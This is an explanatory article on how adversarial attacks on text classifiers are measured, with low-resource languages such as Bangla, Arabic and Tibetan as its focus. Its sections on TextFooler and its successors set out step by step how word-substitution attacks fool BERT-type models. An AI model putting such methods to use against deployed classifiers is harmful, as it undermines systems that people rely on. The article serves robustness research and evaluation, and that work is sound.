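# Measuring adversarial attacks on text classifiers in low-resource languages: success rate, amount of change, fluency and meaning

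## What is attacked and what is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport, travel or politics for a news item. The classifiers in the literature on low-resource languages start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of one or more languages by predicting words in large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune this model, which means they train it further on a much smaller set of texts that people have labelled. They call the fine-tuned classifier under attack the victim model. Most victim models are relatives of BERT, which Google released in 2018. They are small and old by the standards of 2026, but Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, attacked such models in seventy languages because people who work with little data still rely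 on them.

An adversarial attack takes a text $x$ that the victim model $f$ labels correctly, $f(x)=y$, and changes it into an adversarial text $x'$ that the model mislabels, $f(x')\neq y$, but that a human reader would still label $y$. Attackers alter characters, swap words for near-synonyms or rephrase whole sentences. The first such attacks were on images, where a small change to the pixels can be invisible, but Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) point out in *destroR*, a study of Bangla sentiment classifiers, that any edit to a sentence is visible. The altered sentence therefore has to pass for something a person might have written, and evaluators have to measure how well it does so, as well as count wrong labels.

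### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how a change to the input would raise the model's error. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the model's output. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, divide black-box attacks by how much information the model returns. In a score-based attack, the model returns a probability for each label, so the attacker can delete a word, see the probability of the true label fall from, say, 0.93 to 0.71, and conclude that the word matters. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only its top label, so the attacker learns nothing from an edit until that label changes.

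The attacker's access to the model changes the figures a good deal. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on AraBERT, a BERT model for Arabic. Its accuracy fell by 7% when the attacker substituted words without using gradients and by 37% when gradients guided the choice. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that the attacker had little information about the model.

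Papers do not always use the names for these settings consistently. Ahmed and colleagues call their word-swapping attack "gray-box" because it queries the model to find the most important words. Yet they class TextFooler, an English attack that also uses queries to rank words by importance, as black-box. Checking what the attacker read from the model (gradients, probabilities or only a label) is safer than relying on the name. Both the Arabic and the Bangla study use untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder when there are more than two labels.

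### What "low-resource" means

For measuring attacks, a language is low-resource if it lacks the tools that researchers working on English take for granted. A synonym list supplies replacement words. A part-of-speech tagger, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, keeps the attacker from replacing a noun with a verb. A grammar checker counts the errors an attack has introduced. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and the closeness of two vectors serves as an estimate of how close the sentences are in meaning. Lent found ready-made taggers for only 45 of the seventy languages and no sentence encoder for most of them, and adds that many also lack grammar and spelling checkers. The number of speakers hardly matters for this purpose, though some papers use the term for languages with few speakers. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination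 in Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, ties low-resource languages to smaller communities and to regions with little technological infrastructure.

Attackers use these tools to discard bad candidates, and evaluators use them to score the rest. Where a tool is missing, attacks become cruder, and evaluators lack the tool they would have used to detect this.

Labelled data are scarce too. The two collections that Lent used have 860 and 701 training texts per language. The English collections that attack researchers favour are far bigger, with 25,000 training texts in IMDB (film reviews) and 560,000 in Yelp (business reviews).

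Bangla and Arabic are described as low-resource despite having many speakers. More than 230 million people speak Bangla, but Ahmed and colleagues call it low-resource "for this purpose" because it lacks the lexical databases, paraphrase collections and evaluation tools that English attacks rely on. Alajmi and colleagues count over 334 million speakers of Arabic and describe it as low-resource, with complex word structure and many dialects.

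Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, objects to this usage. He lists Arabic (422 million speakers by his figure) and Bengali, also called Bangla (228 million), among the languages that papers have called low-resourced, along with Chinese, Japanese, Dutch and his own Finnish. Speakers of such languages produce text every day, he argues, and a researcher who lacks a data set can collect one from the internet or ask a colleague who has one on a hard drive. He also objects that the label groups these languages with Skolt Sami, which has 300 native speakers. *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) also questions whether languages with millions of speakers are low-resource, and compares languages by the amount of written data available instead of defining a threshold.

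"Low-resource" has no settled definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, groups definitions under four headings: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and software, and speakers' say in what gets built. The most common criterion in the review is missing data, but some papers go by missing tools, and some apply the term to languages with millions of speakers, such as Quechua. According to *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023), most papers use "low resource" and "resource-scarce" interchangeably, although the first makes the shortage sound like a permanent property of the language and the second means too little for some demand. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, reports that over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages count as low-resource under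 the usual high/low split, and criticises the split for hiding differences in word structure, diacritics and available tools.

Judged by the amount of data alone, Hämäläinen has the stronger argument. Lent uses a 2020 classification that ranks languages from class 0 to class 5 by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Arabic is in class 5, with English, and Bengali is in class 3, which Lent counts as medium. *Low-resource Languages* (Magueresse, Carles and Heetderks, 2020) reserves the term for languages with too little data for the direct use of statistical methods. Neither language fits this stricter definition, and both have their own pretrained models. But crawling the web yields raw text, and it takes further work to produce a synonym list or a sentence encoder that has been checked against human judgement. It is therefore defensible to call Bengali "low-resource for this purpose".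 The description is weaker for Arabic, because Alajmi and colleagues could use AraBERT for substitute words and a separate Arabic model for paraphrases.

### Counting successes

Suppose a test set holds $N$ texts. The model labels $C$ of them correctly before the attack, and the attack flips $F$ of those $C$. If the attacker leaves the model's existing errors alone, the standard measures are:

$$\text{accuracy before}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{accuracy after}=\frac{C-F}{N}$$

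$$\text{accuracy drop}=\frac{F}{N},\qquad \text{attack success rate (ASR)}=\frac{F}{C}$$

The drop in accuracy is a difference between two percentages, so its unit is the percentage point. If a model classifies 160 of 200 texts correctly and an attack flips 96 of those 160, accuracy falls from 80% to 32%, a drop of 48 percentage points.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 160 / 200 | 80% |
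| Attack success rate | 96 / 160 | 60% |
| Accuracy after the attack | (160 − 96) / 200 | 32% |
| Accuracy drop | 80% − 32% | 48 points |
| "Success" with the model's own errors included | (96 + 40) / 200 | 68% |

The last row is one minus the accuracy after the attack. It counts 40 texts as successes even though the model had already misclassified them. If a model classified only half its texts correctly, an attack that changed none of its predictions would still score 50%. This matters more for languages with little training data, where classifiers tend to be less accurate even without an attack.

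Most papers leave out the model's original errors, but readers have to check. Alajmi and colleagues exclude them explicitly. Lent attacks only texts that the model had labelled correctly, so defining ASR as one minus the new accuracy is sound, even though it looks like the inflated version. In the example, the model still labels 64 of the 160 texts correctly after the attack, so the new accuracy is 40% and ASR is again 60%. Ahmed and colleagues define ASR as the share of originally correct predictions that an attack flips, and their procedure skips the model's own errors, but elsewhere in the paper they remark that such an error can already count as a successful attack. One of their attacks also produces up to ten adversarial texts for each original, so the share of originals successfully attacked can differ from the share of adversarial texts that succeed.

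ASR equals the accuracy drop divided by the accuracy before the attack, so when a paper leaves its denominator vague, readers can check it against the reported accuracies. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the BERT-Attack method lowers a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 94.7% to 3.3%. Dividing the 91.4-point drop by 94.7 gives 96.5%, which matches the paper's reported success rate.

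The drop in accuracy and the success rate can rank models differently. In one of the word-substitution attacks that Alajmi and colleagues ran, the accuracy of MARBERT, an Arabic model trained partly on dialect, fell from 99% to 60%, and that of the multilingual mBERT fell from 87% to 47.8%. The drops are nearly equal, at 39 and 39.2 percentage points, but dividing them by the starting accuracy gives success rates of about 39% for MARBERT and 45% for mBERT. Alajmi and colleagues also write their drops with a percent sign, so a fall from 94% to 2% appears as a 92% decrease, when it is a decrease of 92 percentage points, or 98% of the starting accuracy.

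Small test sets make these measurements noisier. In the worked example, 160 attacked texts yield an ASR of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 68%. Lent had 134 attacked texts per language and model on average, and relied on averaging across languages, models and repeated runs to reduce the noise. With samples this small, a five-point gap between two attacks on one classifier in one language is little evidence that the attacks differ in strength.

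### Counting changes

The perturbation rate is the share of a text that the attacker changed. At the word level, it is $k/n$ for $k$ changed words out of $n$. Zhao and colleagues show how four attacks altered a 17-word sentence from a film review, "A good film with a solid pedigree...". One changed word gives a rate of 5.88%, two give 11.76% and five give 29.4%. Short texts push the rate up because each word is a larger share of the text. The attack that Zhao and colleagues propose changes 2.3% of the words in IMDB reviews, which average 225 words, and 10.1% in a collection of sentences that average 17 words. That is about five changed words per review and two per sentence, so the rate is higher for the sentences even though fewer words changed.

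The unit used to measure change matters at least as much. If an attacker changes one letter in a sentence of ten words and sixty letters, 10% of the words have changed but only 1.7% of the letters. The gap is wider in languages that put more information into each word. Alajmi and colleagues note that a single Arabic word can carry tense, number and gender along with its basic meaning. For example, *wasayaktubūnahā*, written as one word, means "and they will write it". If the same sixty letters made up five words instead of ten, the one-letter change would affect 20% of the words but still 1.7% of the letters. Word-level rates from English and from a heavily inflected language are therefore on different scales, even when the formula is the same.

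Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. To find it, a program fills in a table in which $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of text $a$ and the first $j$ characters of text $b$. The borders are easy, since turning $i$ characters into nothing takes $i$ deletions: $d(i,0)=i$, and likewise $d(0,j)=j$. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

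$$d(i,j)=\begin{cases}d(i-1,j-1) & \text{if } a_i=b_j\\ 1+\min\{d(i-1,j-1),\ d(i,j-1),\ d(i-1,j)\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the two characters match, the distance carries over unchanged. If they differ, the program takes the smallest of the distances for a substitution, an insertion and a deletion (the three terms in that order) and adds 1. The last cell of the table holds the final distance. The distance from "good" to "food" is 1. The distance from "good" to "harmless", which one of the four attacks put in the film review, is 8 because the two words share no letters. That replacement changes 5.9% of the sentence by words and about 11% by letters, so the letter rate can be higher than the word rate.

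Edit distance is a count, so turning it into a rate means dividing it by the length of the original text, the adversarial text, or whichever is longer. Dividing by the original's length can give a rate above 100% if the adversarial text is much longer. Alajmi and colleagues report edit distance as a percentage called "perturbation rate", though their formula contains no divisor.

The mean perturbation rate also depends on which texts are averaged. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 160 attacked texts, the 96 successes needed changes to 10% of the words, and the attacker altered 30% of the words in each of the other 64 before giving up. The mean is 10% over the successes and 18% over all attempts. It is 6% if the attacker returns the original text after a failure and the evaluator counts that text as unchanged. Each definition is reasonable, but the resulting figures are not comparable.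 Zhao and colleagues report an average rate without specifying which texts it includes. Averaging only the successes also makes a weak attack look better than it is, because the texts the attack succeeds on are the ones that needed little change.

### Fluency, meaning and the true label

To compare meaning automatically, evaluators run both texts through a sentence encoder and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

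$$\cos(\theta)=\frac{\mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{B}}{\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{B}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors in the same direction give 1, and two at a right angle give 0. Real sentence vectors have hundreds of entries, and their directions depend on how the encoder was trained. The same pair of sentences can therefore score differently under the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Zhao and colleagues use for English, and under an encoder that covers Bangla, so a cut-off that works for one may not work for the other.

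Label preservation means that a reader would give the adversarial text the same label as the original, so a human has to judge it. It differs from preservation of meaning, and depending on the task, either can change without the other. Changing "the striker scored" to "the striker did not score" reverses the meaning but leaves the topic label, sport, unchanged. In sentiment classification, the same kind of edit can change the label. Inserting "not" after "would" in "I would buy this phone again for my elder sister" changes the true label from positive to negative. The edit adds only one word to ten, and the new sentence is fluent. An encoder may well place the two sentences close together, since they share all the other words.

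When an edit changes the correct label from "positive" to "negative", an automatic count of successes gets the result backwards. It counts a correct answer of "negative" as a successful attack, because the classifier's answer changed, and a mistaken answer of "positive" as a failed one. Refining the success rate can't fix this, because the program compares the new answer with the old label without checking whether that label is still correct.

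An attack is measured on four things: how often it changes the model's prediction, how much text it changes, whether the result reads naturally, and whether it keeps the original meaning, including whatever determines the label. A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others. For example, a paraphrase may replace most of the words and keep the meaning, and a misspelling may look clumsy without misleading any reader. In the film review from Zhao and colleagues, the sentence with the lowest perturbation rate of the four replaces "good", the word that carried the praise, with "harmless".

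The four measures also conflict when an attacker optimises only success rate. Liu and colleagues traced a simple word-substitution attack step by step on four IMDB reviews. As the probability of the true label fell, the number of replaced words rose quickly and the cosine similarity to the original dropped. They therefore require an adversarial text to fool the model while keeping the original meaning, sounding natural and getting the same label from human readers.

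In a language with few tools, some of the four properties are much harder to measure than others. Measuring success requires a classifier and some labelled texts. Edit distance takes a few lines of code and works in any script, once evaluators have decided what counts as a character. Measuring fluency requires a grammar checker or a language model whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, tracks what speakers find odd. (Ahmed and colleagues use "perplexity" differently, to describe a classifier whose confidence has fallen to near chance.) Measuring meaning requires an encoder tested on the language, and checking that the label is preserved requires people who read the language.

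## TextFooler: the English protocol that others copied

English has all of these tools, and the TextFooler attack uses most of them. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it for the score-based black-box setting in *Is BERT Really Robust?* They reported accuracy before and after the attack, the percentage of words changed, a similarity score, the number of queries to the model and three kinds of human judgement. Later studies adopted this way of reporting results. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reported the same measures for a rival attack, using the same test texts and much the same human checks. *LimeAttack* (2023) still followed TextFooler's human evaluation.

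### How the attack works

TextFooler starts by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word $w$ of a text $X$ in turn and queries the victim model. The importance of the word is the resulting fall in the probability $F_Y$ of the true label $Y$:

$$I_w = F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If deleting a word changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. For example, if the deletion moves a review from 90% positive to 40% positive, the negative label rises from 10% to 60%, and the word's importance is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. TextFooler sorts the words by importance and discards stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would damage the grammar.

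The attack then works down the list. For each word, it finds the 50 nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, where related words are close together, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It substitutes each candidate into the sentence, discards it if a sentence encoder shows that the new sentence is too different from the original, and queries the model with the rest. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the true label and moves on to the next word. In one film review, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" flipped the classifier's label.

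| Step | English resource it assumes |
|---|---|
| Rank the words | Stop-word lists from two software libraries, NLTK and spaCy |
| Find 50 candidates per word | Word vectors tuned to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart |
| Keep the part of speech | spaCy's tagger |
| Keep the meaning of the sentence | Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) |

Ranking words by importance requires little beyond the model's probabilities, so it would work in almost any language. Much of the attack's strength comes from this ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced random words instead of important ones, at the same perturbation rate, BERT still labelled 68.3% of film-review sentences correctly, against 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence filter lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%. An attacker without a sentence encoder therefore gets a higher success rate, and only the quality of the texts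 suffers.

Even in English, the word vectors supply few synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced in a collection of news items. On average, about one of the 30 was a synonym according to WordNet, a large English lexical database, and 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the word. WordNet is a strict standard, but with a list like this, TextFooler relies heavily on its filters to remove unsuitable substitutes.

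The settings of those filters are hard to copy from the paper. Source code comments in TextAttack, a toolkit that reimplements published attacks, describe two discrepancies. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, while the released code uses 0.5. The released code also calculates sentence similarity as one minus the angle between the vectors in radians, because the programmers forgot to divide the angle by π. Its cut-off of 0.5 therefore allows a maximum angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), which corresponds to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.878.

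TextAttack applies this filter to a window of 15 words and skips it for shorter texts. This may explain why removing the filter changed the average similarity only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the attacked sentences average eight words. Jin and colleagues instead attribute the small change to an encoder that is less sensitive on short texts. The published algorithm also compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so several small shifts in meaning can add up.

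### Results on English classifiers

The attack succeeded against all three types of classifier that Jin and colleagues tested. The table shows their results for BERT and for WordCNN, an older kind of neural network.

| Data set | Average words | WordCNN accuracy | Words changed | BERT accuracy | Words changed | Similarity (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 20 | 78.0% → 2.8% | 14.3% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
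| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 89.2% → 0.0% | 3.5% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 93.8% → 1.1% | 8.3% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 91.5% → 1.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Fake News | 885 | 96.7% → 15.9% | 11.0% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |

WordCNN got every IMDB review wrong after TextFooler had changed 3.5% of the words, which is seven or eight words in a review of average length. BERT kept more of its accuracy on every data set, and the attack had to change more words to fool it. On the Fake News data, TextFooler could easily make a classifier call a real article fake, but the reverse was much harder, so the overall figure depends on how many articles of each kind are in the sample.

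Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples, which leaves the denominator unclear. Their accuracy figures show that the rate excludes examples the model misclassified before the attack. On SNLI, one model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, which matches the published success rate of 95.8% only if those examples are left out.

For the human checks they used 100 adversarial texts from MR and 100 from SNLI. Two native speakers of English did each task:

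- They rated grammar from 1 to 5 in a shuffled mix of original and adversarial texts. The averages were 4.22 for the originals and 4.01 for the adversarial texts on MR, and 4.50 and 4.27 on SNLI.
- They labelled the texts in a shuffled mix. The label for the adversarial text matched the label for its original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI.
- They judged whether each adversarial text was similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 and 0.86.

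The labelling task is the most useful of the three because it tests label preservation directly. The 92% agreement is based on 100 texts, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 85% to 96%. Some of the mismatches also arise because raters can disagree with the official label even on unaltered text. The two judges in *LimeAttack* gave the expected label to 81.2% of original film-review sentences and 76.7% of adversarial ones, so the attack did not cause most of their disagreement with the expected labels.

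### What the similarity score adds

The similarity scores in the table fall as the percentage of changed words rises. Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two measures and found that the percentage of changed words accounts for 94% of the variation in the similarity score for classification (r-squared = 0.94) and 97% for sentence pairs. They took this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much an attack alters a text. But if one measure predicts the other so well, reporting both adds little.

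Refitting the line to the fifteen published averages, one for each classifier and data set, gives an r-squared of 0.92 and the equation

$$\text{similarity}\approx 0.97-0.018\times(\text{percentage of words changed})$$

For BERT on IMDB, where the attack changed 6.1% of words, the equation predicts 0.86, which matches the encoder's score. For BERT on AG News, it predicts 0.58, and the encoder gave 0.57. The largest error is for WordCNN on AG News, where the equation predicts 0.70 and the reported score is 0.76. A reader could therefore have estimated most of the column from the word counts, without running an encoder.

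These are averages over many texts, though, so they hide differences between individual replacements. The experiment without the sentence filter is better evidence that the encoder does respond to the choice of words. Without the filter, TextFooler changed only 14.8% of the words on MR, for which the equation predicts a similarity of 0.71, but the reported score was 0.58. On IMDB the prediction is 0.90 and the score was 0.82. In one review, the filtered attack replaced "place" with "spot", and the unfiltered attack replaced it with "mise".

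USE similarity rejects a word like "mise" more easily than one that reverses the meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of a news item and measured similarity with USE. The score fell as they replaced more words, but by nearly the same amount for antonyms as for synonyms. Even with random common words, it stayed above roughly 0.80. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) report that USE scores "This movie is so good" against "This movie is so bad" at 0.90, and against "This movie is so tasty" at 0.89. Both pairs would pass TextFooler's cut-off of 0.878. Herel and colleagues attribute this to the way such encoders learn, largely by predicting a text from its surroundings, because "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts. For sentiment classification, then, the score gives some protection against unrelated words but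 almost none against a replacement that would change the true label.

The scale of the published scores is also uncertain. The average of 0.57 on AG News is hard to reconcile with a filter that requires a cosine of at least 0.878, unless the scores come from the same faulty formula as the filter. In that case, 0.57 corresponds to a cosine of 0.91, and new cosine scores can't be compared directly with TextFooler's column.

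### The 2020 reassessment

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected that attack papers had no shared definition of success. They proposed that an adversarial text must fool the model and satisfy constraints of up to four kinds. They illustrated these with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates semantics, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates grammaticality. A heavily misspelled version, with "5umm3r's" for "summer's", violates the limit on edit distance. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but violates non-suspicion, because a reader may guess that someone has tampered with the line.

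The constraints depend on the attacker's purpose. For example, a pirated document can look altered because the people who download it do not mind. Maintaining the meaning of a text also does not always maintain its correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, against these constraints. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors than in the original text in 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. To test for suspicion, the researchers showed human judges a mix of original and altered film-review sentences and asked which were computer-altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They spotted 57% of TextFooler's sentences and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals.

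### How to ask whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues mainly criticized the question that earlier studies had asked raters. They argue that people asked whether two texts are "similar" may say yes because the texts share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. They instead asked raters how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Ten paid online workers rated each pair, with the differences highlighted. A text passes if its average rating is at least 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

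On MR alone, TextFooler scored 3.37 out of 5. That is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues obtained on the same data set by asking about similarity. The wording alone cannot explain the gap, because the victim models, raters and display also differed. Herel and colleagues asked five fluent English speakers whether pairs had a "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues reject, but only about 43% of TextFooler's successes on the same film-review collection passed.

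How the texts are shown to raters probably matters as much as how the question is worded. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed raters a short passage with the changed word highlighted and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly toward disagreement. Hauser and colleagues suspect that raters who see two long documents differing in a few words will not bother to look for the differences.

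A sound survey would therefore highlight the changes when asking about meaning, and ask for the label separately, without showing the original. It also needs control items. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) included pairs of identical texts to show how high raters score when nothing has changed. Morris and colleagues recommend adding easy pairs with known answers to catch careless raters. A survey should also report how far the raters agree. In Morris and colleagues' own survey of the original attacks, only about five of the ten raters, on average, chose the most popular of the five answers.

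### What stricter thresholds did to the success rate

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set the filters. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Keeping that minimum, they generated adversarial texts at sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder trained for similarity, so the same number would not be equally strict with USE or an encoder for another language.

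They kept TextFooler's search method, enforced the new thresholds and added LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. Against BERT, success collapsed:

| Data set | ASR, original filters | ASR, stricter filters | Fall in points | Meaning rating (1–5), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
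| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 | not rated |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 | not rated |

Most of the fall in success came from the word threshold. Without it, success on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker, LanguageTool, raised it only to 11.6%. LanguageTool found no new errors after the change, but this overstates how well it worked, because it was used both to filter the examples and to evaluate them. It also misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news texts, LanguageTool found about one error per text.

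Hauser and colleagues point out that the new thresholds discard replacements that people accepted at lower similarity scores, so some of the lost successes were valid. The opposite error also occurs, since an average rating of 4 can include texts whose meaning has changed.

Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of valid successes without setting a similarity threshold. If raters accept a fraction $q$ of single-word replacements, and a fraction $p(i)$ of successful attacks change $i$ words, the share in which every replacement is acceptable is approximately

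$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ was about 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. About 4% of all its successes were estimated to be valid. This estimate assumes that replacements are independent and that a single bad word makes a text invalid. Ratings of whole texts vary more. Figures from Herel and colleagues imply that about 8% of successes on Yelp kept their meaning, compared with the 43% on film-review sentences. The exact share of valid successes is uncertain, but all of these estimates are below half.

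### Comparing attacks under the same constraints

An attack success rate has no meaning apart from the constraints under which the attacker obtained it. Jin and colleagues reported 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for GeneticAttack on IMDB, which looks like a better search for replacements. But the two attacks had different limits. TextFooler accepted word pairs with a cosine of 0.5, and GeneticAttack required 0.75. (Papers sometimes give such limits as distances. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, so a maximum of 0.5 is the same rule as a minimum cosine of 0.75.)

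When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods on MR under identical constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded more often than TextFooler, by 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's filters and by 12.0% to 10.6% under the stricter ones. The earlier ranking of the two attacks had therefore depended on their different filters. GeneticAttack also needed at least 40 times as many queries.

Adding one constraint can change an attack's success rate more than any difference between search methods. Li and colleagues' BERT-Attack takes its replacement words from a language model and originally had no minimum word similarity. Hauser and colleagues measured its success rate on AG News at 79.4%, which fell to 20.7% when they required a word similarity of at least 0.5, as TextFooler does. TextAttack's documentation now warns that a higher success rate may come from looser constraints. A fair comparison has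 to hold the constraints fixed or report success rates across a range of them, as trade-off curves do.

Most later work did not adopt the stricter thresholds. Of the attacks whose settings Chiang and Lee list, A2T (2021) came closer, with minimums of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences. CLARE (2021) required only 0.7 for sentences, which is looser than TextFooler. Later evaluations also kept the old question about similarity. Raters for *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) scored it from 0 to 1, and *LimeAttack* reported a similarity of 4.5 out of 5.

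The strict version may leave researchers with too few successful attacks to study. When Herel and colleagues ran it with USE as the encoder, it succeeded on between 0.3% and 2.6% of texts, and three of the four data sets had too few successes to rate. They then built a different encoder from classifiers trained on seven labelled English data sets, and it scores the pair "so good" and "so bad" at 0.63. With TextFooler's search, this encoder raised the valid success rate on film-review sentences from 41.5% to 61.4% but lowered the plain success rate from 96.4% to 89.0%. Few other languages have the labelled data needed to build such an encoder, and there was no sentence encoder for most of the seventy languages in which Lent ran a multilingual TextFooler.

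## Tibetan: edit distance, visual similarity and human acceptance

TSAttacker and TSTricker, the first two published attacks on Tibetan classifiers, have no part-of-speech tagger, sentence encoder or grammar checker to reject bad replacements. A research group centred on Tibet University built both and at first judged the adversarial texts mainly by edit distance. For a third attack, TSCheater, the group also measured cosine similarity, compared images of the text and used human annotators. All three attacks ran on the same classifiers and test texts, so differences in their scores do not come from different data.

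The group used 9,276 news titles from the website China Tibet Online, in twelve classes such as politics, tourism and medicine. They also used 10,000 sentences translated from Chinese, half positive and half negative. The test sets contain 927 titles and 1,000 sentences. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on each collection, giving eight victim models. The four are Tibetan-BERT, trained on Tibetan alone, and three sizes of CINO, a multilingual model for minority languages of China. Without any attack, the victim models label 65% to 70% of titles and 71% to 80% of sentences correctly. The English BERT models that TextFooler attacked started from 86% or more, so errors the models make without an attack matter much more in Tibetan.

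### Letters, syllables and words

Written Tibetan has 30 consonant letters and 4 vowel letters, each with its own code in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. A syllable has one to seven letters, and a mark called the *tsheg* separates syllables. A word has one or more syllables, but the *tsheg* does not show where a word ends.

The word *bod yig* ("written Tibetan") has two syllables and six letters. If an attacker changes *yig* to *yid* ("mind"), the edit affects one of its six letters (17%), one of its two syllables (50%) and the whole word (100%).

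A program can find the syllables by splitting the text at each *tsheg*, but to find words it needs a segmentation tool, which makes mistakes. Cao, Qun and colleagues (2024), who introduced TSTricker in *Multi-Granularity Tibetan Textual Adversarial Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model*, note that their word-level attack depends on how well this tool works. A perturbation rate measured in words would also depend on the tool.

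Edit distance in letters, the finest unit, compares character codes rather than the shapes a reader sees. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* that Chinese national standards contain two coded character sets for Tibetan, so the same text can have more than one encoding. They also mention the Latin x and the Cyrillic х, which look alike but have different codes. Swapping one for the other adds 1 to the edit distance, although no reader would notice.

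### The same attack in two units

*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2023) describes TSAttacker, which replaces syllables in Tibetan text. The attack uses vectors for 7,652 syllables from a public collection, and replaces a syllable only with one whose vector is within 45 degrees of the original's. For each syllable, it finds the replacement that most reduces the probability of the true label. It then makes the replacements in order of importance until the classifier's label changes.

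The paper on TSAttacker and the later comparisons give very different edit distances for this attack on the same classifier, CINO-base fine-tuned on news titles:

| Measure | TSAttacker paper | Later comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 36.46 points | 36.46 points |
| Average edit distance | 1.64 | 5.06 |
| Unit of edit distance | syllables | letters |

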